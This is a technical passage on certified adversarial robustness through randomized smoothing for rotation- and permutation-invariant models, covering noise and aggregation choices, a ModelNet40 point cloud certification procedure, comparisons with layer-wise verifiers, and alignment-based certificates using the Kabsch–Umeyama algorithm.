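- If it varies with the row number, rotations and translations survive but reorderings do not, because a point gets different noise when it moves to another row.
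- If it varies with the chemical element, for example with more noise on hydrogen than on carbon, rotations and translations survive, and so do reorderings that move each atom's element along with its position. The certificate then assumes that the attacker cannot change the elements.

Hong and colleagues also allow noise with a nonzero mean, since a fixed offset does not change the formula for the radius. But if the model is rotation-invariant, an offset that differs between points generally breaks the symmetry, because it does not rotate with the point cloud. Using the same offset for all points preserves the symmetry if the base model is also translation-invariant.

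### Aggregating outputs that have a direction

Suppose a base model predicts the forces (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) on an atom from three noisy copies of a flat molecule. The coordinatewise median is (0, 0). Rotating the molecule by 45 degrees changes the forces to (0, 0), (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). Their median is (0, 1.41), which becomes (1, 1) when we rotate it back. The smoothed force on the atom is therefore zero in one orientation and has length 1.41 in the other, so equivariant robustness would require a tolerance δ of at least 1.41 even with ε = 0.

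The mean is (0.67, 0.67) in both cases because averaging commutes with every affine transformation (a linear map followed by a shift). Center smoothing also passes the test. In practice, it returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others, here (0, 0), and rotation does not change these distances.

The median breaks the symmetry only for outputs that rotate with the input. A molecule's energy is a single number that does not change when the molecule rotates. The group therefore acts trivially on the output, and all four aggregation rules, including the median, preserve the symmetry.

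Center smoothing also has a minor exception. If half of the outputs equal (1, 0) and half equal (−1, 0), there are two smallest balls, each of radius zero. A half turn leaves this distribution unchanged but swaps the two centers, so no rule for picking one can be equivariant. Schuchardt and colleagues implicitly assume a unique center in their proof. Exact ties are unlikely with continuous outputs, but near ties make the prediction unstable.

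The usual certificate for the mean requires outputs within known limits, because a few enormous outputs could otherwise move the mean arbitrarily far. Clipping each coordinate, say to the range from −1 to 1, provides such limits but breaks rotation symmetry. For example, it shortens the force (1.2, 0) to (1, 0). If the same force is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (0.85, 0.85), and clipping leaves its length at 1.2.

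Clipping the length avoids this because it shortens any vector longer than 1 to length 1 without changing its direction, whatever its orientation. Every coordinate then lies between −1 and 1, so the certificate for the mean still applies.

Turning an image by 20 degrees should add 20 degrees to a predicted angle, wrapping around at 360. Because of the wraparound, this is not an affine transformation, and averaging the predictions can break equivariance. If two noisy copies give 350 and 30 degrees, their mean is 190. Turning the image by 20 degrees changes the predictions to 10 and 50, whose mean is 30 instead of the 210 that equivariance requires.

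*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) certifies averaged real-valued outputs and tests its method on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits. Averaging angles as plain numbers is safe if the outputs stay away from the jump from 360° to 0°. Otherwise, one can average unit vectors pointing in the predicted directions, or use center smoothing with the angle between two directions as the output distance.

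### Which combinations to use

The noise determines which input distance one can certify, and the aggregation rule determines what one can guarantee about the output. The first table covers noise.

| Noise | Symmetries it keeps | What it certifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, one σ | reorderings, rotations, reflections, translations | Frobenius distance |
| Gaussian, separate vertical σ | reorderings, translations, rotations about the vertical axis | Frobenius distance after dividing each coordinate difference by its σ |
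| Gaussian, one σ per element | rotations, reflections, translations, reorderings that move elements with positions | the same weighted distance |
| Laplace or uniform, one scale | reorderings, translations, quarter turns about the axes | sum of absolute coordinate changes, or the largest of them |
| Random scaling of the cloud | reorderings, rotations, reflections | a range of scale factors |
| Random edge insertions and deletions in a graph | relabelings of the nodes | weighted number of changed edges |

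The second table covers aggregation rules. "Keeps" here refers to the way the group acts on the outputs.

| Rule | Suitable outputs | Symmetries it keeps | What it bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | one label, or one per point | unchanged labels, reorderings of per-point labels | changes of label |
| Mean | bounded numbers or vectors | reorderings, all affine transformations | an interval per coordinate |
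| Coordinatewise median | numbers, bounded or not | reorderings, shifting and rescaling single coordinates, quarter turns | an interval per coordinate |
| Center smoothing | anything with a suitable distance | all isometries of the output distance | the output distance |

For a classifier that is invariant to rotations and reorderings, isotropic Gaussian noise with a majority vote is the natural choice. For energies, the median can replace the vote. Forces need either the mean of force vectors with clipped lengths or center smoothing, which Schuchardt and colleagues used in their experiments.

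Schuchardt and colleagues point out that any of these rules can be combined with any noise for which probability bounds exist. The rules for real-valued outputs also reduce to classification, because deciding whether an output is at most some threshold a is a two-class problem, so the two-class bounds apply. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a perturbation of size ε, the median output for the perturbed input lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the outputs for the original input. For ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. For another kind of noise, its own bounds replace the Gaussian ones.

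For a vector, the mean and median each give one interval per coordinate, and these intervals form a box. To prove that the output moves by at most δ, this box must fit inside the ball of radius δ around the original prediction. If each coordinate of a force can move by 0.1 either way, the smallest valid δ is the distance to a corner, 0.173. The appendix of Schuchardt and colleagues reverses this condition and requires the box to contain the ball. A box that extends 0.1 in one direction and 1 in another contains a ball of radius 0.1, but the output can still move by 1.

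Zhang and Frank's approach to the mean does not use thresholds. If the outputs on noisy copies have variance at most C, the smoothed output changes by less than δ for all perturbations shorter than

σ · √( ln(1 + δ²/C) )

With σ = 0.2, C = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the radius is 0.167. If the smoothed output is known to have a small gradient, the second formula gives a larger radius, such as 0.197 for a gradient of length 0.1.

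For force vectors, one can set C to the largest variance in any direction. The formula then bounds the length of the change without favoring any coordinate axes. The formula does not require bounded outputs, but a finite sample cannot give an upper bound on the variance of arbitrary unbounded outputs. In practice, one has to know a limit on the outputs or assume something about how often extreme values occur.

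### Noise that depends on the input

The best σ varies between inputs. An input with a clear majority could tolerate more noise and get a larger radius, whereas one near a decision boundary needs less noise to be classified correctly. Adapting σ to each input creates one problem for the symmetry and another for the certificate.

To preserve the symmetry, σ must be constant on each orbit. A σ equal to a tenth of the root-mean-square distance of the points from their center meets this condition for rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings. A tenth of the longest side of the axis-aligned bounding box fails for rotations. For example, the four corners of a unit square fit into a box with side 1, but after a 45-degree turn the box has side 1.41, so σ grows by 41%.

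If the noise is anisotropic, its axes must rotate with the input. When every point's noise has the same 3 × 3 covariance matrix S(X), this requires S(XRᵀ) = R S(X) Rᵀ for every rotation R. One could align the noise with the point cloud's principal axes, the directions in which its points are most and least spread out.

These rules make the noise equivariant, but they do not make the ordinary certificate valid, because its proof compares a Gaussian at X with the same Gaussian at X′. If the noise depends on the input, the two Gaussians can have different covariances. Noise aligned with the principal axes can change abruptly. For four points at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), moving the first two outward by 0.01 makes the principal axis horizontal, while moving the other two outward instead makes it vertical. The two resulting clouds are 0.02 apart, but their noise differs by a 90-degree rotation.

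Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, work out what happens when only the size of isotropic noise varies. Let σ₀ be the standard deviation at X and σ₁ the one at X′. When the two differ, the boundary of the worst-case region is a sphere instead of a flat sheet. If σ₁ is too far below σ₀, nothing can be certified from p alone, however close X′ is to X. Their results for 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, apply equally to a cloud of 1,024 points in space:

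| Probability p of the top class | Smallest possible σ₁/σ₀ |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.973 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 |

High-dimensional noise has an almost constant norm. In 3,072 dimensions, the norm is about 55.4σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. Reducing σ by 2.7% therefore shifts the typical norm by about two standard deviations, and a worst-case base model could distinguish the two noise levels by the norm alone.

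The limit is looser for small molecules. For 20 atoms, or 60 coordinates, the condition of Súkeník and colleagues gives a smallest ratio of about 0.81 at p = 0.9. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, and σ₁ has to be closer to σ₀ when X′ is some distance away. The radius at X also depends on σ at every nearby X′. Súkeník and colleagues found that their own design, which varies σ slowly enough to allow a proof, eased some of the problems of a constant σ but needed further improvement.

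*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the limit by keeping σ constant near each input. A first smoothed classifier, which always uses the same noise level, chooses σ from a short list, and a second one predicts the class with that σ. Each has a certified radius. Within the smaller of the two radii, σ is constant, so the ordinary proof applies and the class does not change either. Outside that radius, σ may change by any amount. Each certificate gets half of the permitted failure probability α.

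On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier input-dependent methods by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. It needed about 60% more computation per prediction than ordinary smoothing.

This design also works for symmetric models. The component that chooses σ is a classifier with Gaussian noise and a majority vote. If its base model is invariant, the chosen σ is constant on each orbit by Theorem 1. If the second base model is also invariant, the whole system is invariant and its radius holds in registration distance. Sun and colleagues tested the design only on images and removed the noise with a diffusion model before classification. For point clouds, this denoiser would have to be equivariant too.

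Some earlier methods kept σ locally constant by storing a ball around each test input together with its σ, so their predictions depend on which inputs came before. The stored balls also break the symmetry, because a rotated copy of an earlier input can lie outside that input's ball and get a different σ.

In the most adaptive version of the method by Hong and colleagues, a network computes the noise from the clean input X, and the certificate assumes the same noise for every perturbed input X′. The certificate is correct for a classifier with that fixed noise. However, a deployed system that receives X′ does not have X, so it would compute the noise from X′, which the certificate does not cover. Hong and colleagues argue that a certificate always concerns one particular clean input. That is also true of ordinary smoothing, but an ordinary smoothed classifier can be run on X′ without X. The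 versions of their method with fixed noise for the whole dataset do not have this problem.

### Equivariance with finitely many samples

Proposition 3 concerns the ideal smoothed model, which aggregates the whole distribution of outputs. A real system aggregates n random samples, so its prediction is random too. Its prediction on g • X, computed with fresh noise, has the same distribution as its prediction on X transformed by g, but the two are generally not equal.

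Suppose each coordinate of a predicted force has a standard deviation of 0.5 across noisy copies of the input. The mean over 10,000 copies then has a standard error of 0.005, and two independent runs typically differ by about 0.007 per coordinate. If the second run uses a rotated input and its result is rotated back, a difference of this size is not evidence of broken equivariance.

For votes, the effect matters mainly when the result is close. In a two-class task where the top class has a true probability of 0.52, a plain count of 100 votes picks the other class about 31% of the time. With 10,000 votes, this happens about three times in 100,000. The statistical certification test would usually abstain with only 100 votes.

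Fixing the random seed makes the predictions repeatable but does not preserve the symmetry, because it adds the same noise to differently oriented inputs. The draw (0.1, 0) moves the point (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), at distance 1.1 from the origin. After a quarter turn, the point is at (0, 1), and the same draw moves it to (0.1, 1), at distance 1.005. Even a rotation-invariant base model may therefore give the two noisy points different labels.

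A test of an implementation should transform the noise together with the input. If noise E₁, …, Eₙ is added to X, then EᵢRᵀ is added to the rotated input XRᵀ, so the second set of noisy copies is an exact rotation of the first. With an equivariant base model and aggregation rule, the results must agree up to the rotation and rounding error. Schuchardt and colleagues prove this agreement for the sampled versions of their rules, including center smoothing. Any larger difference means that the base model or the aggregation rule breaks the symmetry. The test does not check whether the noise distribution is symmetric, because it rotates the noise explicitly. An implementation with Laplace noise can therefore pass even though the Laplace distribution changes under rotation.

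The Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to the total number of votes if we reuse each draw of noise in several orientations to make every prediction more symmetric. The copies are not independent, and the Monte Carlo estimate described by Cullen and colleagues requires independent samples.

The certificate still holds because the ideal smoothed model gives the top class exactly the same probability on X and on every rotated copy. A lower bound on that probability computed for X therefore applies to all of them. Running the procedure again on a rotated copy may give a radius of 0.26 instead of 0.25, and each value is valid with probability at least 1 − α. Reporting the larger of the two can double the failure probability, so each run should use α/2 if the larger value will be reported.

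## Certifying a point cloud classifier, step by step

If a classifier ignores the order of the points, smoothing it with Gaussian noise and a majority vote gives a certificate in correspondence distance. Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on ModelNet40 with two standard networks. PointNet processes each point separately, then takes the maximum of each feature over all points (max pooling). DGCNN also links each point to its 20 nearest neighbors, which gives it information about local shape.

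### The procedure

1. Check that the base model is invariant to reordering. Pooling ensures this in both networks. Each network first multiplies the cloud by a 3 × 3 matrix that a smaller network, the T-Net, predicts from the cloud. The T-Net also pools over the points, so its matrix does not depend on their order. To test an implementation, shuffle the rows of some noisy clouds and compare the class scores, which should agree up to rounding error. Preprocessing can break the invariance, for example if it keeps only the first 1,024 rows of a longer scan.
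2. Train a separate base model for each candidate σ, adding noise of that σ to the training clouds. Schuchardt and colleagues used 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, for clouds scaled to fit inside a ball of radius one.
3. Choose σ on validation data, according to the radius needed. To certify a radius of 0.3 with 10,000 copies, at most 3 copies may disagree with the top class at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.2 about 590 may disagree, and at σ = 0.25 about 1,050. A larger σ allows more disagreement but also causes more of it.
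4. Run the usual two batches on each test cloud: 1,000 noisy copies to pick the candidate class, and 10,000 fresh ones for the lower bound p on its probability, with α = 0.001. If the first batch picks the wrong class, the usual result is an abstention. Dropout must be off, and batch normalization must use its stored averages. Otherwise the output for one copy depends on the other copies in the batch.
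5. Report the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) in correspondence distance, which Proposition 2 permits because the smoothed model is invariant to reordering.

The radius at σ = 0.2 depends on the vote as follows.

| Votes for the candidate, of 10,000 | Lower bound p | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,000 | 0.686 | 0.10 |
| 9,090 | 0.900 | 0.26 |
| 9,900 | 0.987 | 0.44 |
| 9,990 | 0.998 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.64 |

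These radii do not apply to registration distance. The T-Net is meant to turn objects into a common pose, but it learns to do so from data, so the common pose is not guaranteed. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore treat both networks as invariant only to reordering of the points.

The certified radius applies to the cloud that receives the noise. If a system first rescales each scan to the unit ball, the certificate covers changes to the rescaled cloud. An attacker who moves the outermost point of the raw scan changes the scale factor, which shifts every other point in the rescaled cloud. To cover such an attack, one has to bound the total change it causes after rescaling.

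### Results on ModelNet40

Schuchardt and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each object and certified all 2,468 test clouds. They repeated training and certification with five random seeds and averaged the results. The accuracies below are for the smoothed models at radius zero.

| σ | PointNet | DGCNN | Largest possible radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 88% | 90.4% | 0.16 |
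| 0.20 | above 80% | above 80% | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 75.5% | 79.9% | 0.80 |

Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.25 multiplies the largest possible radius by five but lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points for PointNet and 10.5 for DGCNN. The two networks have almost the same certified accuracy at most radii when σ = 0.05, but DGCNN's is up to 6.3 points higher when σ = 0.25. The certificate uses only the votes, so this difference means that DGCNN's predictions are more stable under strong noise.

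Certifying one model on the whole test set took 82 minutes for PointNet and 602 for DGCNN, or about 2 and 15 seconds per cloud. PointNet ran on an older consumer graphics card (a GTX 1080 Ti) and DGCNN on a much faster data-center card (an A100), so the difference on equal hardware would be larger. Nearly all of this time is spent on the 27 million network evaluations, 11,000 for each cloud. Checking 50 radii instead of one adds almost no time, because every radius uses the same votes.

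### The ceiling set by sampling

The last column of the table above gives the largest radius that the number of copies allows. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same vote, p is only 0.001^(1/10,000) = 0.99931, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. For σ = 0.2, the radius cannot exceed 0.64, even if the base model classifies every noisy copy correctly. A certified accuracy of zero beyond 0.64 is therefore not evidence that the model is fragile at those radii.

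The ceiling also depends on α, though weakly. With α = 0.001 for each cloud, up to 2.5 of the 2,468 certificates may be invalid on average. Dividing α by 2,468 gives 99.9% confidence that all of them are valid, and lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.2 only from 0.64 to 0.59.

### Verifiers written for one architecture

Proposition 2 works with any proof of ordinary robustness, including proofs that trace a perturbation through the layers of a particular network. A verifier that produces such a proof bounds each neuron's output from below and above by linear functions of the input, over the set of allowed inputs. At the last layer, it checks whether the correct class has the highest score over the whole set. These proofs need no noise and have no failure probability. They apply to the original network, so each prediction takes only one forward pass. But if the bounds are loose, the check fails even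 for a robust network.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first such verifier for point clouds. The main difficulty was max pooling. Existing verifiers bounded the maximum over all points from above by a constant, which discards how the maximum depends on the input. 3DCertify takes the maximum over groups of up to ten values at a time and keeps a linear upper bound for each group. For clouds of 1,024 points and rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis, this raised the certified share of correctly classified clouds from 28.1% to 37.1%. With 64 points the share was 93.5%, so precision still falls steeply as clouds grow.

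The training method matters even more. Lorenz and colleagues let every coordinate change by up to 0.01 in clouds of 64 points and tested 100 objects:

| Training | Accuracy | Certified, of the correctly classified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0% |
| On adversarial examples | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| With provable bounds | 77.6% | 91.4% |

Training with provable bounds means minimizing an upper bound on the loss over all allowed inputs. With 2,048 points, this training gave 77.4% accuracy, and 94.9% of the correctly classified clouds were certified.

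Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a cloud of 1,024 points by 0.01 moves the cloud a Frobenius distance of 0.55, so a smoothing certificate needs a radius of 0.55 to cover every change that this limit allows. At σ = 0.2, this requires almost all copies to agree. Conversely, the limit of 0.01 per coordinate rules out moving a single point by 0.1, which a radius of 0.26 covers.

3DCertify cannot handle the T-Net, because the network multiplies the cloud by a matrix that itself depends on the cloud. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, solved this by bounding the product of two uncertain numbers. If x lies between l₁ and u₁, and y between l₂ and u₂, then

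l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂ ≤ xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂

The left inequality holds because (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, and the right one because (x − l₁)(u₂ − y) cannot be negative. Both bounds are linear, so the verifier can pass them on to later layers. It then searches for the largest perturbation size at which the proof still succeeds.

Mu and colleagues report an average certified ℓ₂ radius of 0.959 for a PointNet with nine layers and 1,024 points. Schuchardt and colleagues quote this figure as evidence that specialized verifiers can be stronger than smoothing, since PointNet's invariance turns the radius directly into a correspondence distance. The figure exceeds the sampling ceiling at σ = 0.2 and the ceiling of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. Certifying 0.959 by smoothing would take a unanimous vote of about 110,000 copies at σ = 0.25 and 8.5 million at σ = 0.2.

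But 0.959 is the average radius over 100 test clouds that the network classifies correctly, and the smallest is 0.006. An average does not show how many clouds are robust at radius 0.3 or 0.6, so it does not give a point on a certified accuracy curve. The network classifies 80.2% of clouds correctly, about as many as the smoothed models at σ = 0.2.

There are also reasons to doubt the number itself:

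- For a PointNet with five layers, the same number of points and no T-Net, the average is only 0.039. A T-Net may make a network more robust, and the attacks that Mu and colleagues ran did need perturbations about four times as large. The certified radius grew by a factor of 24, although bounding an additional multiplication normally makes a proof looser.
- The average for a limit on each coordinate is 0.374 for the same network. If the clouds fit inside the unit ball, as is usual for ModelNet40, an attacker could then move every point by up to 0.65, enough to destroy most shapes.
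- For one network with 64 points, the smallest successful attack changed each coordinate by less than 0.02, while the smallest certified limit is 0.021. If both figures refer to the same clouds, as the paper's description implies, at least one must be wrong.
- The definition in the paper limits the movement of each point separately, but the formula for the bounds fits a limit on the whole cloud. Schuchardt and colleagues read 0.959 as a limit on the whole cloud.

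The comparison would be much more informative if someone ran both methods on the same clouds and reported certified accuracy at the same radii. Until then, 0.959 is weak evidence that verifiers outperform smoothing on PointNet.

Verifiers also need new bounds for each new type of layer. 3DVerifier does not work for DGCNN, whose neighbor links can change when points move. Later work has mostly tightened the bounds for known layers. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds on 3DCertify and certifies more clouds on seven PointNets when each coordinate can change by 0.005. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) certifies networks against geometric transformations of images.

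In 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues knew of no specialized verifier for networks with a continuous symmetry such as rotation equivariance, and none seems to have appeared since. Zhang and Frank certify a network equivariant to rotations and reflections of images, but they use smoothing. A verifier would be useful because a proof in Frobenius distance would immediately cover all rotations. 3DCertify can prove that ordinary PointNets are robust to rotations, but it has to split the range of angles into small pieces. It certified 95.7% of the correctly classified clouds for rotations of up to 60 degrees about the vertical axis, and 58.7% for rotations of up to 5 degrees about each of the three axes.

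### Removing the noise before classification

Training with noise requires a new classifier for each σ. Denoised smoothing instead places a denoiser D in front of a classifier h trained only on clean data, so the base model classifies each noisy copy Z as h(D(Z)). The ordinary certificate still applies because it holds for any base model, and accuracy improves if the denoised copies resemble the clean clouds h was trained on.

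With a diffusion model, the procedure starts by choosing the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ. The model estimates the noise in the copy, and the denoiser subtracts this estimate once. If the true noise is σE and the estimate is σÊ, the result is

D(X + σE) = X + σ(E − Ê)

so any error in the estimate moves the cloud away from X by an amount proportional to σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that denoised images were further from the originals at higher noise levels. The classifier therefore receives inputs unlike its training data. To correct for this, they search for noise that leads to a high classification error after denoising, and train the classifier on the results. Their gains are on images, so the benefit for point clouds remains to be measured.

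The denoiser must preserve the symmetry too. If it is equivariant under reordering and the classifier is invariant, then

h(D(PZ)) = h(P·D(Z)) = h(D(Z))

for every permutation matrix P, so the combined model is invariant. A denoiser that reads the rows as a sequence generally violates the first equality. The certificate then holds in Frobenius distance, but Proposition 2 no longer extends it to correspondence distance. For a rotation-invariant classifier, the denoiser must also commute with rotations. One trained only on upright chairs may distort a chair lying on its side, and the classifier's invariance cannot repair that.

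### Signs that something has gone wrong

One recent comparison reports that smoothing fails almost completely on point clouds. In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) smoothed a DGCNN on ModelNet40 with σ = 0.5 and could certify nothing beyond a radius of 0.02. Schuchardt and colleagues obtained radii of up to 0.8 with the same type of network and half the noise.

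At σ = 0.5, the root-mean-square displacement of a point is 0.87 in a cloud that fits inside a ball of radius one, so little of the shape survives. Zhou and colleagues also do not mention training this baseline with noise. They argue that smoothing is unsuitable because small movements change which points are neighbors and can alter preprocessing such as outlier removal. However, the proof requires only that the original and perturbed clouds have the same number of coordinates, and any later processing of a noisy copy is part of the base model. The result is therefore evidence about σ and training rather than smoothing in general.

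Their own method divides the cloud into 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, classifies each group and takes a majority vote. It assigns points to groups using a graph Fourier transform, which separates coarse from fine variation in the shape. They report certified radii of up to about 0.12, but the proof has a gap. It aims to show that a small perturbation leaves most groups with the same points, but those points have still moved, so the classifier may label a group differently even when its membership hasn't changed. The proof also uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2 for x below 1/4, which is false for every positive x.

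Several common problems can be recognized from the votes and the curve of certified accuracy:

- Accuracy at radius zero is low, although the base model was trained with the right noise. σ is probably too large. A smaller σ should restore accuracy, at the price of a lower ceiling.
- The base model is accurate on clean clouds but fails on single noisy copies even at small σ. It was probably trained without noise, or with a different σ.
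- The procedure often abstains because the vote is close to even. With 10,000 copies, the candidate needs about 5,155 votes. If its true probability is 0.51, about 24,000 copies give an even chance of a certificate. If it is below one half, more copies do not help.
- The procedure often abstains although the candidate is far ahead. With 40 classes, the candidate may have a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up only 0.1. The two-class formula then gives a radius of 0.12 at σ = 0.2, where the simpler formula abstains. It needs a valid upper bound for the runner-up, for example by bounding all 40 classes with α/40 each.
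- Certified accuracy stays high up to 3.2σ and then drops to zero. Many clouds have reached the sampling ceiling, and a larger σ or more copies may certify larger radii.
- An attack repeatedly changes the smoothed model's prediction by a clear margin inside the certified radius. Sampling error cannot explain this, so the implementation must contain a mistake. Likely causes are reusing the first batch of votes, discarding some copies, or scaling the cloud differently when certifying and when attacking.

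## Using the model's invariance to certify more inputs

By Proposition 2, the certified radius of a rotation-invariant classifier also covers clouds that have been perturbed slightly and then rotated. Using this for a given cloud requires finding a rotation that brings it back inside the radius. Invariance may also allow a larger radius to begin with. Schuchardt and Günnemann studied both uses of invariance in 2022. They call their certificates gray-box because they combine the output probabilities with one known fact about the model's internals. A black-box certificate, such as the one in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), depends only on p.

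### The orbit-based certificate

Let B be the set of inputs for which smoothing has proved the prediction constant, usually a ball around X. Take any input X″ in B and any group element g. The smoothed model is invariant, as Theorem 1 guarantees for Gaussian noise and a majority vote, so

f(g • X″) = f(X″) = f(X)

The prediction is therefore constant on B and all its transformed copies. We can check a perturbed cloud X′ by looking for a group element that moves it into B. Schuchardt and colleagues generalized this result a year later in Proposition 2.

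The extension needs no further runs of the network and adds no failure probability.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* applies a similar argument to networks without smoothing. The margin between the top class and its rival is constant along an orbit, as is the norm of the margin's gradient. The paper concludes that equivariant networks have tighter robustness bounds throughout the input space. But this constancy shows only that the bound is the same for every rotated copy of an input, and that bound could still be small. The paper also computes its bounds with CLEVER, which estimates the steepness of the margin from sampled gradients and so proves nothing about the points between the samples.

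### Translations: subtract the mean shift

For a model invariant to translation, the best alignment has a simple formula. Write Δ = X′ − X for the perturbation and Δ̄ for its average over the points. The sum of squared distances Σₙ ‖Δₙ − t‖² is smallest when t = Δ̄, so the orbit-based certificate covers X′ if

‖Δ − 1Δ̄ᵀ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Moving each of 1,024 points by 0.1 in the same direction gives a perturbation of Frobenius norm 3.2. Subtracting the mean shift leaves a centered norm of 0. If one of the points also moves by 0.2 at right angles to the shared shift, the ordinary norm is 3.21 and the centered norm is 0.20. A radius of 0.256 in the centered norm covers this cloud, while the black-box certificate would need a radius more than twelve times as large.

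### Rotations: alignment by singular value decomposition

For rotations, the task is to find the R that minimizes ‖X − X′Rᵀ‖. Squaring and multiplying out gives

‖X − X′Rᵀ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖X′‖² − 2·tr(R·M), with M = X′ᵀX

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best rotation maximizes tr(R·M). For points in space, M is a 3 × 3 matrix however many points there are.

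The standard solution is the Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm. *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019) gives a short proof that the algorithm is correct. The algorithm uses the singular value decomposition M = V·S·Wᵀ, which exists for any square matrix M. Here V and W are orthogonal, and S is diagonal, with the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ 0 as its diagonal entries.

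1. If the model is also invariant to translation, subtract from each cloud the average of its points.
2. Compute M = X′ᵀX and its decomposition V·S·Wᵀ.
3. If det(V)·det(W) is positive, set R = W·Vᵀ.
4. If it is negative, W·Vᵀ is a reflection. Set R = W·diag(1, 1, −1)·Vᵀ instead.
5. Compute ‖X − X′Rᵀ‖ and compare it with the certified radius.

This works because tr(R·M) equals tr(WᵀRV·S) and WᵀRV is orthogonal. None of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, so the trace is at most s₁ + s₂ + s₃. Choosing R = W·Vᵀ turns WᵀRV into the identity and reaches this bound. When the determinant is negative, no rotation can reach it, because WᵀRV then has determinant −1 and must reverse at least one direction. Reversing the direction with the smallest singular value reduces the trace least, so the maximum is s₁ + s₂ − s₃.

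In the earlier example of two atoms at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), turning the molecule by 90 degrees and moving each atom outward by 0.1 puts the atoms at (0, 1.1, 0) and (0, −1.1, 0). The only nonzero entry of M is 2.2, so the singular values are 2.2, 0 and 0. The squared distance after alignment is 2 + 2.42 − 4.4 = 0.02, and its square root is the registration distance of 0.14.

Step 4 matters for mirror images. Suppose three points lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and a reflection moves the first to (−1, 0, 0). The singular values are 9, 4 and 1, and the determinant is negative. If only rotations about the origin are allowed, the smallest squared distance is 14 + 14 − 2·(9 + 4 − 1) = 4, so the best alignment leaves a distance of 2. Skipping the correction would give a distance of 0 and wrongly extend the certificate of a model whose output can differ between the two forms. For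 a model invariant under E(3), reflections are allowed and step 4 should be left out.

Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall show that a rigid motion that fails to map the average of one cloud onto the average of the other adds N times the squared gap between the two averages to the squared distance. Centering both clouds first and then solving for the rotation therefore also finds the best combination of translation and rotation.

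*Optimal alignment of Lorentz orientation and generalization to matrix Lie groups* (2025) notes that the algorithm extends to any number of dimensions, while a well-known quaternion-based alternative works only in three. Neither handles the Lorentz transformations of special relativity, which mix space and time. These transformations do not preserve Frobenius distance, so the equivalence between balls and action-induced distance would also fail for them.

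### Adding reorderings

If the group includes reorderings, the search has to find both a permutation and a rotation. For a fixed rotation, finding the best one-to-one matching is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. For a fixed matching, the singular value decomposition gives the best rotation. Finding the best pair is hard because a search that alternates between these two steps can get stuck. For example, it might leave a chair facing the wrong way, where neither a small rotation nor a new matching improves the fit.

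Any alignment that brings X′ within the certified radius of X is enough for a certificate, even if a better one exists. Suppose the radius is 0.256 and some permutation and rotation bring X′ to within 0.25 of X. The true registration distance is then at most 0.25, so the prediction is the same for both inputs. A poor search can therefore miss inputs that the best alignment would certify, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

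One can start the alternating search from several rotations and stop as soon as the distance falls below the radius. If the experimenter applied a known rotation and reordering, undoing them is often enough. But the matching must be one-to-one. Common registration software pairs each point with its nearest neighbor and may use the same neighbor twice, so the distance it reports can be smaller than the registration distance and can't be used to certify an input.

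A quick check can also rule out some cases. It centers both clouds, sorts the points of each by distance from the center, and compares the two sorted lists of distances. Rotating or reordering a cloud leaves its list unchanged, and the Euclidean distance between the two lists never exceeds the registration distance. If the distance between the lists is larger than the certified radius, no alignment will bring X′ within that radius.

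### How much the alignment gains

Alignment can reduce the distance from several units to almost nothing when an attack contains a rotation or a translation, but it reduces the distance very little when the attack ignores the symmetry. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and small rotations and translations move it in only six independent directions. Alignment removes the part of a small perturbation that lies along these six directions. If the perturbation points in a random direction, this reduces its squared norm by 0.2% on average, and its norm by 0.1%. For a molecule of 20 atoms, with 60 coordinates, the reductions are 10% and about 5%.

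The orbit-based certificate is therefore useful mainly because of the attacks it covers. It does not make the model harder to fool by moving single points.

### Deriving the tight certificate

The orbit-based certificate starts from the ordinary radius, so it still allows for a worst-case half-space model that is usually not invariant. The alternative is to search for the worst case only among invariant models. The resulting certificate is tight if some invariant model with the same probability p attains this worst case.

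Let A be the set of inputs that the base model assigns to the top class. If the model is invariant, A contains either all of an orbit or none of it. The model's labels on one representative of each orbit therefore describe the whole model. For point clouds in the plane, the representative could be the rotated copy whose first point lies on the positive horizontal axis.

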